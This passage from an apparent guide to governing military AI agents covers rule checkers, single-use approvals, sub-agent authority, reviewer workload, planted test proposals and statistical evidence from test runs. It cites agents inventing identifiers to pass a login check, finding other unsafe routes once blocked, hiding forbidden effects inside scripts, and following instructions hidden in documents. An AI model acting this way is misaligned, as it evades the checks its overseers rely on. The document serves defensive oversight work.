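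The checker should fetch the data for the fourth step itself, because an agent that could supply the age of a status report might invent it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such software, describes models that invented user identifiers to get past a login check and found other unsafe routes after a checker blocked the direct one.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, write each rule in three parts: the event that triggers it, the facts to check and the response. One of their rules makes an assistant ask its user before it transfers money to anyone who isn't a verified family member. The earlier schedule row for maintenance companies can take a similar form:

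```
RULE    Move a maintenance company
WHEN    an agent calls send_order(company, destination, start_time)

REFUSE  if the caller is not the theatre's force-allocation agent
        or the company is not one of the theatre's six
        or the date is after December 31, 2026
        or the model, the tools or the agent's task have changed

REFER   to the duty logistics officer
        if the company has a task in support of the main effort
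        or its status report is six hours old or more
        or the move would leave its support area without a company
        or the agent has sent two such orders in the past 24 hours

HOLD    this exact order for the duty logistics officer
        and the area that would lose the company

ALLOW   the order once, if both accept within an hour
        and every check above still passes;
        otherwise REFUSE

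LOG     the order, the result and the reason in every case
```

The checker repeats its checks after approval because the facts may have changed. If the agent proposes five moves before it has sent any that day, all five reach the officer. Even if she approves them all, only two can go out, because the checker counts the day's sent moves again before each one.

A real schedule produces many rules, and two may conflict. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it. This is sensible when several offices write rules without reading each other's.

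### Closing the ways round

The checker works only if every route to the action passes through it. Drafting an order and sending it should therefore require separate tools with separate credentials. The checker keeps the credential for sending and uses it after approval. If the agent had that credential, it could log in to the order system directly.

A general-purpose tool can undo this separation. An agent that can run scripts could write one that sends the order, and a checker that reads only the tool call may see just a request to run a script. *ActPlane* (2026) compared five kinds of enforcement on 190 recorded runs. A monitor inside the operating system, which observes what programs do, detected 77.2% of the violations. Three other methods, including a prompt filter and a text search of tool calls, detected only 34–40%, and almost none when a script hid the forbidden effect.

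Even the operating-system monitor missed almost a quarter. Engineers should therefore avoid giving a military agent a tool that runs scripts. If the agent needs one, they can put it on a machine whose network connection reaches only the checker.

Armed forces can also build the rule into a tool they own. Reddy and colleagues found that separate checks added little in a simulated shop whose tools already rejected forbidden changes. A separate checker is still necessary for tools from a vendor and for limits that span several tools.

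### Short-lived permissions

A permission should last only as long as the task that needs it. The convoy agent might have access to threat reports for two hours while it plans one delivery. If a hidden instruction takes over the agent that evening, the agent can no longer read the reports. A commander should also be able to withdraw a permission immediately, so the checker has to look up the current permissions at every call.

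Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, automates much of this work. A model drafts a list of permitted calls from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then compares the new list with the old one. It automatically applies revisions that only remove permissions, but asks for approval if any are added. In the email example, a hidden instruction might fool the model into requesting permission to send mail, but the request would still need approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

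Organizations can also set Progent to approve every addition automatically, which would remove that protection. For a military agent, the authority schedule should set the outer limit on permissions, so that an officer answering these requests could restore a permission listed in the schedule but not create a new one.

### Approval of one exact action

An officer's approval of one order doesn't cover a similar one. When the checker holds an order for approval, it should compute a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the order's action, object, recipients, time and full text. The officer's acceptance includes this code, and the checker computes it again just before the tool runs. If anyone has changed the target, added a recipient or edited a sentence, the codes differ and the approval is void.

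The fingerprint also has to cover what a name refers to. Suppose a disclosure officer approves a report for a mailing list called "coalition liaison", and someone then adds an officer from another country to the list. The request looks the same, but the report would now reach someone the disclosure officer never considered. The checker should replace the list with the individual addresses before it computes the fingerprint. An approval to isolate "segment 4" should also name the router ports.

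Palumbo and colleagues' system can require that the recorded events leading to an action include an approval. In their example, the approval covers the agent's current session. That is too broad for a reassignment order, because an agent could use the officer's approval of one move to make another. Each approval should work once and expire if the agent doesn't use it in time.

### Totals and sequences

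Some limits depend on what the agent has already done. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which of these limits a program can enforce if it must decide before each irreversible action. It can enforce a daily cap exactly by adding each proposed amount to a running total. It can't enforce a rule that every payment must eventually lead to a confirmation, because it has to allow or refuse the payment before it can know whether the confirmation will come. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the money has already gone, but refusing the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm it.

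A rule that every maintenance company must be replaced after it departs has the same flaw. Reversing the order fixes this, because the checker then allows a company to depart only after its replacement has arrived. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents software for rules about order, such as requiring a login before any access to data.

A single limit can also cover different kinds of action combined. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the agent pauses for a person's authorization once the total reaches a budget set by the commander. In a hypothetical mission, eight drones have a budget of 5 each and a shared budget of 25, so the group has to pause before all eight have used up their own budgets.

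The budget would catch small actions that add up to a serious commitment. But a drone with a budget of 5 could take five completely irreversible actions before it had to pause, so the budget can't replace approval for actions that are dangerous on their own.

### Sub-agents

A sub-agent should receive only the authority its task needs, and never more than its parent has. If the parent may reassign six companies until December, a sub-agent planning for the northern area might get authority over two of them for an hour. Its orders count towards the parent's daily limit, and its authority ends no later than the parent's. The checker should issue the sub-agent's credential, because a parent that issued it could grant too much authority. Richard and colleagues warn that sub-agents may join a system after its certification, so the checker should refuse any it doesn't recognize.

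A sub-agent with little authority can still influence one with more. Suppose the sub-agent reads a road report that contains a hidden instruction and passes the instruction to its parent as advice. The parent has authority to propose orders, so if it follows the advice, its call looks normal. Applying the sub-agent's limits to everything the parent does afterwards would be safe but would leave the parent unable to do its job.

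Palumbo and colleagues offer a compromise. Their software traces which messages and documents could have influenced each action, including across several agents, and blocks the action if particular combinations of sources could have influenced it. For example, it blocks a message to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a secret file could have influenced it. For the force-allocation agent, a similar rule could require approval for any order that depends on text from outside the military's systems, even if the order would normally go out automatically.

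### When approval doesn't arrive

Burak Oktenli, who researches authority in autonomous systems, made a related proposal in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that US policy requires human judgement over the use of force but provides no mechanism for it. An autonomous system may finish an action before its supervisor can intervene. Steps that look harmless individually may cause harm together, and an adversary can manipulate a model into abandoning its own restraint.

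Oktenli would have a component outside the model decide whether an action is permitted, ideally hardware that the AI system doesn't control. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a limited time for authorization and abort if none arrived. The more critical the target, the more human involvement the action would need. An operator would see four possible outcomes: act, hand to a human, hold or abort. Oktenli reports no tests of this design.

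His default of inaction suits most engagements. The target may escape if nobody authorizes a strike, but nobody can undo a strike that kills the wrong people. The same reasoning applies to releasing intelligence, but not to the missile defence described earlier.

In cyber defence, waiting can often do more harm than acting. Oktenli opens with the example of a largely automated intrusion that targeted roughly thirty organizations and moved faster than any human team could. If a defensive agent had to stop whenever its approver was unavailable overnight, such an attacker could continue until morning.

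When nobody is available to review an action, the approval rule reduces to a comparison of two harms. As before, let p be the chance that the action is wrong and H the harm if a wrong action goes ahead. Let D be the loss if a right action never happens. Acting is the better default when:

**(1 − p) × D > p × H**

In the earlier example of isolating a site, p was 0.05 and H was 40,000 staff hours. Acting is then better if failing to isolate the site would lose more than about 2,105 staff hours, and serious ransomware could easily do that. But an attacker may have caused both the alarms and the silence. If that possibility raises p to 0.5, the break-even point rises to 40,000 hours, and waiting is probably better.

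The default therefore has to be set for each action, as in these illustrative cases:

| Action | If no approval arrives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a target | Abort | Nobody can undo a wrongful killing |
| Release a report to a partner | Keep the report and call another disclosure officer | Nobody can recall the report, but the partner may need a warning |
| Move a maintenance company | Let the proposal lapse | The agent can propose the move again with newer data |
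| Isolate a whole site | Wait, call the deputies and take the smaller steps already approved | An attacker may have caused the silence |
| Isolate an office segment with 50 users during a ransomware alarm | Act after five minutes | A wrong isolation loses at most about 400 working hours in a day |
| Continue a surveillance flight after losing contact | Return to base | The drone can't wait in the air indefinitely |

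If an action goes ahead when the officer doesn't respond, it is at the level "act unless stopped", even if the officer's screen has a button marked "approve". The schedule should list the office segment at that level so that the commander who signs it knows what she is accepting.

The last row shows that inaction isn't always possible. As a middle course, Sahoo suggests that agents that miss a scheduled check-in with their operator take only reversible actions until contact resumes. For a drone, that could mean flying home with its camera on, but not dropping a sensor or moving closer to a border.

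The checker also needs a default for when it fails. Reddy and colleagues let an action proceed if their checking software crashed, to avoid blocking legitimate requests. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a crash should stop a reassignment order. It may be better to let the quarantine of an office workstation proceed, if a separate program still enforces the cap. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, while Palumbo and colleagues let whoever deploys their system choose the default.

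### What the tests have found

Several groups have measured how much such checkers help. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports results for PCAS, a checker with rules similar to those of Palumbo and colleagues. The others tested their own designs:

| Checker | What the test measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec (Wang and colleagues) | Hazardous tasks that a household robot carried out, by type of hazard | 0–78.57% | 0% |
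| AgentSpec | Safe tasks that the robot completed | 58.62% | 54.26% |
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | Successful attacks in the AgentDojo test | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | Successful attacks in the ASB test | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| Four airline rules (Reddy and colleagues) | Tasks with the right result | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| PCAS (*Before the Tool Call*) | Compliance with policy | 48% | 93% |
| Soteria with Claude Opus 4.6 (He and colleagues) | Airline tasks completed without breaking a rule | 52% | 88% |

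In Soteria, the agent writes a plan, software checks it against the rules before the first action, and a monitor then checks each call. Soteria prevented every rule violation in 207 tasks with four models, while no rival kept more than 93% of tasks free of violations. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, planning and checking the plan kept 80% of tasks free of violations, and adding the monitor raised that to 100%. This increase is good evidence for enforcing limits outside the model.

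The 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because He and colleagues used the same rules to block actions and to count violations. They also corrected some wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. A unit that writes its own rules would need to audit them to find such mistakes.

Results can also change when someone else runs the test. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code. When He and colleagues tested it on their own tasks, 46.5% to 93% were free of violations, depending on the model and the type of task. The gap could be due to the different tasks or to He and colleagues having a rival system to promote.

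A single bad rule can block a lot of legitimate work. Of Reddy and colleagues' four rules, the one on cancellations blocked 161 actions, all correctly, but only 5% of another rule's blocks were correct. If a rule for emergency resupply were that inaccurate, it would stop 19 legitimate orders for every wrong one. Testers should therefore measure each rule separately.

Letting a model write the rules saves effort but leaves gaps. In Wang and colleagues' tests, rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught about 71% of the robot's hazardous actions. Newer models may do better, but a person still has to compare the rules with the schedule line by line. The rules for each set of tasks took He and colleagues a few hours to produce, which seems worthwhile for an agent that sends orders.

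All these tests used civilian or household tasks, and most of the attacks were ready-made. Ray shows that an error rate measured under ordinary conditions may not hold when an attacker can change what a fallible judge sees. The figures support building a checker, but they don't predict how often one would fail in war.

### What a checker cannot see

An agent can follow every rule and still get its task wrong. Soteria's agents broke no rules, yet their success rates ranged from 9.3% to 90.4%. Reddy and colleagues' checks prevented the violations they covered, but the agent still got 58% of its tasks wrong.

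Blocking an action can leave a task unfinished. Without a checker, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of one set of file and document tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all within the rules. It had probably broken a rule to finish some of the tasks it no longer completed. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) also found a persistent gap between safety and capability in agents that had to pass such checks. A commander should expect an agent with firm limits to ask for help more often, and have someone available to take over.

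The guarantee also depends on how well the rules are written. Palumbo and colleagues exclude from their guarantee any unsafe action that the policy itself permits. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) likewise notes that Progent's protection depends on people writing correct and complete policies. If the schedule omits the condition that each support area must keep one maintenance company, the checker will let the last company leave, even if it enforces every other condition perfectly.

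Some conditions, such as whether a sentence exposes an informant, are hard to write as rules, and any model that judges them will sometimes be wrong. Richard and colleagues note that a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than anything a program can prove. They recommend executable rules for the outer limits of an agent's behaviour, such as which actions need authorization.

Within those limits, the checker can't tell a good decision from a bad one. The agent may propose moving a maintenance company that isn't assigned to support the main effort, has a recent status report, and would leave another company in its area. That order would pass every check, but the crews may have worked for 30 hours without sleep, or the colonel at the destination may have said on the phone that he is about to withdraw. Unless someone has entered those facts in a system the checker reads, the duty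 logistics officer will receive the order with no sign that she should reject it.

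## Making human approval a real check

The duty logistics officer can stop the order for the exhausted maintenance company only if she finds out information the checker lacks, and an approve button doesn't ensure that she will. Richard and colleagues warn that having an operator present isn't enough to establish oversight, because agents give operators more to supervise and less time to intervene.

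### What a reviewer needs

Approval works as a check only if the reviewer has:

- enough time to examine the proposal
- information that doesn't come from the agent's own summary
- the competence to recognize a bad proposal
- the authority to refuse it
- no penalty for refusing

To check the agent's claim that the company is available, the officer needs a few minutes, the crews' duty hours and the company commander's phone number. If her screen shows only the claim, she has no independent information to check it against.

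The person approving an order needs to see what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled users' files. In 31 of them, users had approved prompts that didn't make the effects clear. A request to move a company should state which area would lose it, for how long, and what it would take to bring it back.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied how software practitioners grant permissions, also recommends showing users what an action would do and whether it can be undone. It adds that users should be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, if the officer refuses to move the tired company at noon, the agent may propose the same move for one o'clock.

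An officer who has never moved a maintenance company may not think to ask whether its soldiers have slept enough. If she needs a colonel's permission to refuse a move but not to approve one, she will mostly approve. The same is likely if her superiors complain about every delay, since they won't notice the accidents a delay prevents. A commander who questions refusals should question as many approvals.

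### Sixty proposals an hour

If the agent makes 60 proposals an hour and each takes three minutes to review, the reviews take 180 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy three reviewers full time. A single reviewer would have at most one minute for each proposal.

Three reviewers are still too few because proposals arrive unevenly. When several arrive together, a queue forms, and reviewers with no spare time can't clear it. Under standard queueing assumptions (random arrivals and reviews of varying length), four reviewers keep the average wait to about a minute and a half, and five cut it to about 20 seconds.

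A commander has several ways to reduce the load or meet it, shown here with illustrative figures:

| Remedy | Review work per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer proposals: the agent sends only the 20 most valuable moves | 60 minutes | The unit loses the smaller gains from the other 40 |
| Grouped approvals: 12 plans of five moves, at eight minutes each | 96 minutes | The officer may accept one bad move to keep four good ones |
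| Better filtering: software refuses 15 proposals that break a rule | 135 minutes | Nobody sees a good proposal that a faulty rule refused |
| More staff: four reviewers at all times | 180 minutes | About 17 people, each working 40 hours a week |
| No approval: the action moves to "act and report" | None | Wrong moves go ahead |

The last remedy, removing the approval gate, is sometimes the most honest. In the earlier maintenance example, 5% of proposed moves are wrong, a wrong move wastes 40 hours and waiting for approval takes one hour. A one-minute review then saves time only if the officer catches at least 48% of the wrong moves. If she catches fewer, the gate wastes more time than it saves. Removing it also makes it clear to everyone that nobody is checking, which gives the commander a reason to cap the number of moves and watch the results.

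That option isn't available for a strike or any other action reserved for a person. In those cases the agent has to slow down to the reviewers' speed. At three minutes per proposal, each officer can review at most 20 an hour.

### Experiments with military decision aids

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people follow an AI system's advice on a military task. The study gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

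People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course on AI could therefore make officers rely on it more. But these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance rather than error. Participants had got only about 53% of their practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

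Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%. These estimates adjust for differences such as practice scores (the cadets got 77% of practice rounds right and the civilians 52%).

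Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the civilians, and made only 20 such errors in total. They were also students working at a desk, so the result may not hold for tired officers in a war.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44–45% of the easier rounds. The number of rounds they counted suggests that this figure includes people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change, so it may overstate distrust of AI.

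The aircraft task tests whether people follow bad advice, but not whether they notice a problem when the software raises no alarm. Older research on automation is more relevant to the second question. Across 18 experiments, more automation generally improved performance while the automation worked, but people did worse when it failed and they had to take over. The harm was most likely when the software went from analysing information to choosing an action, the step from the second to the third of the four stages described earlier.

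*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in simulated air traffic control. When the software failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, people who had been getting less help from it stepped in faster. An officer who approves finished plans all year may likewise lose the skill she needs to judge them. Planning a few moves by hand each week would take time but keep her in practice.

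### Experiments with people supervising agents

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions, and seven of them, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another decided only on the actions a model had flagged. A third group started by writing standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action.

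| Group | Average number of prompts | Share of overreaching actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Sees only flagged actions | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Writes standing rules first | 10.9 | 66.8% |

People in the first group spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. In the second group, the model had flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people still approved nearly half of them. Filtering and fewer prompts don't guarantee a more careful review. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. It then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

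Participants had nothing real at stake, and some of the agent's overreach was helpful. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. An officer who answers for the result would presumably be stricter. Yan also ran the study alone, and added some participants to the third group after random assignment had ended. Still, asking people for approval protected them only weakly, even when the question was in plain language.

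*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that are harder to see. Its 36 participants did programming tasks with a coding agent whose work was correct, failed visibly, or contained a defect that the available checks didn't reveal. They readily noticed visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

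The duty officer could make the same mistake by opening the company's status report, seeing that it is recent, and never asking when the crews last slept. In interviews before the experiment, one user described checking an agent's work closely at first, then leaving it alone once it had done well. An officer may therefore be least careful with the agent that has the best record.

### Explanations, confidence displays and delays

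One possible remedy is a clearer explanation of the agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 12 employees of a technology company. Each judged eight answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. They saw the agent's usual log of steps and screenshots for all eight answers. For four of them, they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked to the evidence for each.

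Accuracy was 72.9% with the usual log and 77.1% with the new display, which is no meaningful difference in such a small study. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The slight improvement came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the usual log. People who missed an error were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. People who found an error were faster with it, taking about 230 seconds instead of 271.

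The new display probably did little to improve accuracy because it relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. The duty officer's ticks should instead come from ordinary software that checks the crews' hours in the original records against the limit.

The three minutes assumed in the workload calculation may be too little for a complicated proposal. Participants took nearly four minutes per answer and still missed almost half of the errors.

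Telling people how far to trust an adviser has mixed effects. In the aircraft experiment, the researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time for the tested advisers and 4.6% for those in training, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good training. But the descriptions were unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, so a false claim of extensive testing would have misled the cadets more than the civilians. A unit should display the error rate that its own testers measured for that kind of proposal, not the agent's own confidence figure.

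None of these experiments tested a forced delay, such as an approve button that stays inactive for 30 seconds. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest studying ways to make people think before they accept an answer. A delay gives the officer time to read, but she may not use it to read, and at 60 approvals an hour the delays would take up 30 minutes. For a few important decisions, the software could instead ask her what she would do, and only then show the agent's proposal. The aircraft experiment used that order, and some people still switched to wrong advice.

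### Signs that review has failed

The log of approvals can reveal three warning signs:

- The officer approves nearly everything.
- She decides faster than anyone could read the proposal.
- She records no reasons.

A 300-word order takes more than a minute to read, so an approver who accepts it after eight seconds probably didn't read it. Decisions that get faster whenever the queue gets longer are also suspicious.

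*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Software that stops asking after a long run of approvals could therefore remove the check permanently because an officer was tired. Users also remove it themselves. In 80 of the incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, they had let the agent act without prompts, when the alternative could be hundreds of prompts in a session.

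Each sign can have an innocent explanation. The officer may approve an order in eight seconds because she discussed it with the company commander ten minutes earlier. Recorded reasons can also make an unchecked approval look checked, because people who have to type something will type "OK". It is better to ask the officer for one fact that she could know only by checking, such as when the crews' last shift ended.

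A high approval rate may simply mean that the agent is good. Consider two units that both approve 98% of proposals and never refuse a correct one:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals that are wrong | 2% | 20% |
| Share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch | 100% | 10% |
| Share of all proposals that reviewers refuse | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong moves that go ahead, per 1,000 proposals | 0 | 180 |

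The approval rate can't tell these units apart, and neither can the number of refusals.

### Planting wrong proposals

A test team can tell the two units apart by adding proposals it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers refuse. Airports test screeners the same way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

Suppose the team plants 20 wrong proposals in each of two units, and reviewers in both units refuse 2% of the agent's real proposals. Reviewers in the first unit refuse 18 of the planted proposals, so they catch about 90% of errors, and the agent is wrong about 0.02 ÷ 0.9 = 2.2% of the time. Reviewers in the second unit refuse only two, so they catch about 10%, and the agent is wrong about 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 20% of the time. This calculation assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that every refusal of a real proposal is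 correct. A second officer should re-examine a sample of those refusals to check the second assumption.

Twenty tests give only a rough estimate of reviewers' catch rate. If they catch 18, their true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. This estimate is good enough to distinguish a working review from a failed one, but not to compare two good officers.

The planted proposals need some care:

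- The errors should resemble real ones. A proposal to move a company into the sea tests nothing.
- The reviewer must be able to find the error with the information and time she normally has.
- The checker must refuse to carry out a planted proposal, even if she approves it.
- The software should reveal the test as soon as she decides, so that she doesn't warn a real company about an imaginary move.
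- Planted proposals should be rare, because people who expect an error every few minutes look harder than usual.

If one in every 100 proposals is a planted test and an agent makes 60 proposals an hour, there would be about five tests in an eight-hour shift and 20 in a little over four shifts. The tests would add only about 1% to the review work.

Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when. A commander who punishes everyone who fails one will teach officers to refuse anything unusual. If the catch rate is low, she should first check the workload and the display, since most officers would fail with eight seconds and a misleading summary. Tests of strike approval should be run only in exercises, because a false target planted during live operations could distract an officer from a real attack or lead someone to act on it by another route. However, people may be more alert in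 an exercise than on an ordinary night.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the officer approves the move, a driver falls asleep on the way, and two people die. Her name is on the approval, so she is the easiest person to blame. Whether she deserves it depends on what she could have done:

| What happened | Who mainly answers for it |
|---|---|
| A developer's update removed the crews' hours from the display, and nobody told the unit | The developer |
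| The hours were in another system, but the officer had a minute per proposal and had warned her commander that she couldn't keep up | The commander |
| The hours were on the screen, she had three minutes, and she approved without looking | The officer |

If investigators blame the officer in either of the first two cases, the display and the workload will stay the same, and her replacement will probably make the same mistake. When an approver has no real chance to intervene, her approval shields her superiors from blame without making people on the road any safer.

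The developer should be responsible for ensuring that the display is accurate, the approval gate works, and the unit knows about the agent's known faults. But if the commander accepted the update without having anyone test it, she shares responsibility for the missing hours.

Commanders answer for the agent's authority levels, the number of reviewers and the pace of work. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian doctrine under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. The paper argues that as machines become more autonomous, people move from controlling each action to commanding, which includes setting the purpose and the acceptable risk in advance. A commander who decides more in advance has more to answer for when those decisions are wrong. Kahn and colleagues likewise point out that if staff trust an algorithm more than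 its accuracy warrants because they are following procedure, the cause lies with the senior levels of the organization rather than with the operator's automation bias.

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that greater autonomy spreads authority across designers, commanders and operators, which makes it harder to attribute an outcome to any of them. Better records can reduce this problem. The authority schedule should name the people who chose the level and set the number of reviewers, as well as the approver. For each approval, the log should keep an exact copy of what the officer saw, how long she had it open and how many other proposals were waiting.

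The approver is accountable for the decisions she had a fair chance to make, and she has a duty to report when she can no longer review proposals properly. When she does, the software should record her warning, notify the commander and hold new proposals. The commander then has to send help, reduce the flow of proposals or authorise, in her own name, a level that doesn't require approval.

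## Testing an agent and changing its authority

A commander who wants to remove an approval gate needs evidence of how the agent behaves when nobody checks it. Mistakes in the most realistic tests do real harm, so she should field the agent in stages and move to the next stage only when the results so far justify it.

### Five stages of fielding

For the force-allocation agent, the stages could look like this:

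| Stage | What the agent does | What good results can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Works through old cases, such as last year's repair backlogs | A simulation |
| Simulation | Sends orders to simulated units, some of them under attack | "Read" on live networks |
| Running beside staff | Makes proposals from live data, and nobody acts on them | "Recommend" and "prepare" |
| Limited use | Works for one support area, with a low daily cap | "Act after approval" there, and later perhaps "act and report" |
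| Wider use | Works for more areas, added one at a time | The same level in each new area |

Replay takes few resources, so testers can run hundreds of cases overnight. However, as Richard and colleagues explain, replay software answers the agent's queries with saved responses, so it covers only what somebody recorded. If the agent asks about a bridge that nobody asked about last year, the software has no saved response to return. Replay also can't show what would have happened if the staff had acted differently.

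Testers can use a simulation to see the consequences of an agent's actions, and they can add rare events and attackers to it. They should test all the agents together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two models and got unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

When the agent is tested alongside staff officers, the software should hide the agent's proposals until the officers have decided. Otherwise the comparison partly measures how readily officers follow the agent. A disagreement doesn't always mean the agent was wrong, so experts should grade both decisions without knowing which one the agent made.

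*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) offers a way to use such grades. An organization first sets the highest error rate it will accept among outputs released without review, say 2%, and the acceptable chance of picking a release rule that breaks this limit, say 5%. Experts grade outputs from a pilot, and the method selects, from the rules that pass, the one that releases the most outputs. The grades must come from outputs that the rule would actually release. If night moves are the ones that would skip review, a good average over all moves is weak evidence that the error rate for night moves is acceptable.

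A clean record from limited use can mislead testers. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that if a reviewer rejects the bad cases, the record is evidence about the reviewer, not the agent. Testers should therefore count the agent's errors before review, including any action the checker blocks.

Lt. Gen. Eubank of US Army Cyber Command said in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point". But people still check all the agents' work, so this record can't show what the agents would do alone. The checks may also be cursory. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports Eubank's claim that an agent can do in two days what took a support officer six months. If checking the work takes a tenth as long as the officer took to do it, reviewing two days of the agent's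 output would take about 12 working days.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose testers run the agent 300 times and see no violation, meaning no attempt at an action outside its authority. The true violation rate could still be above zero. If it is ε, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − ε)³⁰⁰. Testers usually rule out any rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely, so the highest rate they can't rule out satisfies:

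(1 − ε)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same answer. At that rate, an agent that takes 50 actions a day could still commit a violation about every two days.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Violations still possible at 50 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13 a day |
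| 60 | 4.9% | More than two a day |
| 300 | 1% | One every two days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 20 days |
| 55,000 | 0.005% | One a year |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* criticizes a rule that promotes an agent after ten clean approvals, because the number was picked rather than derived. It also warns that failures can add up even when the rate per action is low. At a 0.5% failure rate, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

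Ordinary mistakes need a different test, because the commander can tolerate some of them. In the earlier example, requiring approval for maintenance moves is worthwhile if the agent is wrong more than 3.8% of the time. With 300 graded proposals, the upper bound on its error rate falls below 3.8% only if the graders find at most five errors. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would make six on average, so it would fail this test more often than not. With 1,000 proposals, the same agent could make up to 27 errors and would pass about 95% of the time. The testers should fix the number of proposals in advance, because otherwise they may stop when the agent happens to have made few errors.

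Counting results this way works only if someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, accepts repeated accurate results as a standard of trust for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check the vehicle. Language models that help plan operations pose a different challenge, because two good officers may disagree about a plan. When graders disagree, their disagreements also belong in the test report.

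### When the runs are not independent or representative

The 1% figure holds only if the runs are independent of each other and resemble real use, and both conditions can fail for military agents.

If an agent keeps memory between cases and testers clear its memory before every run, they learn little about how the agent will behave after six weeks in a headquarters. If they don't clear it, one false note can spoil 50 runs in a row, or an early success can make the next 50 easier. Repeating scenarios also makes runs less independent. If the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times, and the agent does much the same thing each time, the testers have closer to 30 independent runs, and the upper bound is nearly 10%.

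New tools change what the agent can do. If engineers connect it to a fuel database after the tests, none of the 300 runs will show how it behaves when a fuel shortage conflicts with a repair backlog.

An adversary poses a greater risk because he can choose inputs that mislead the agent. A strange phrase might mislead it in only one of every 10,000 ordinary road reports, so testers would probably never see the failure. An enemy who discovers the phrase can put it in every report he plants.

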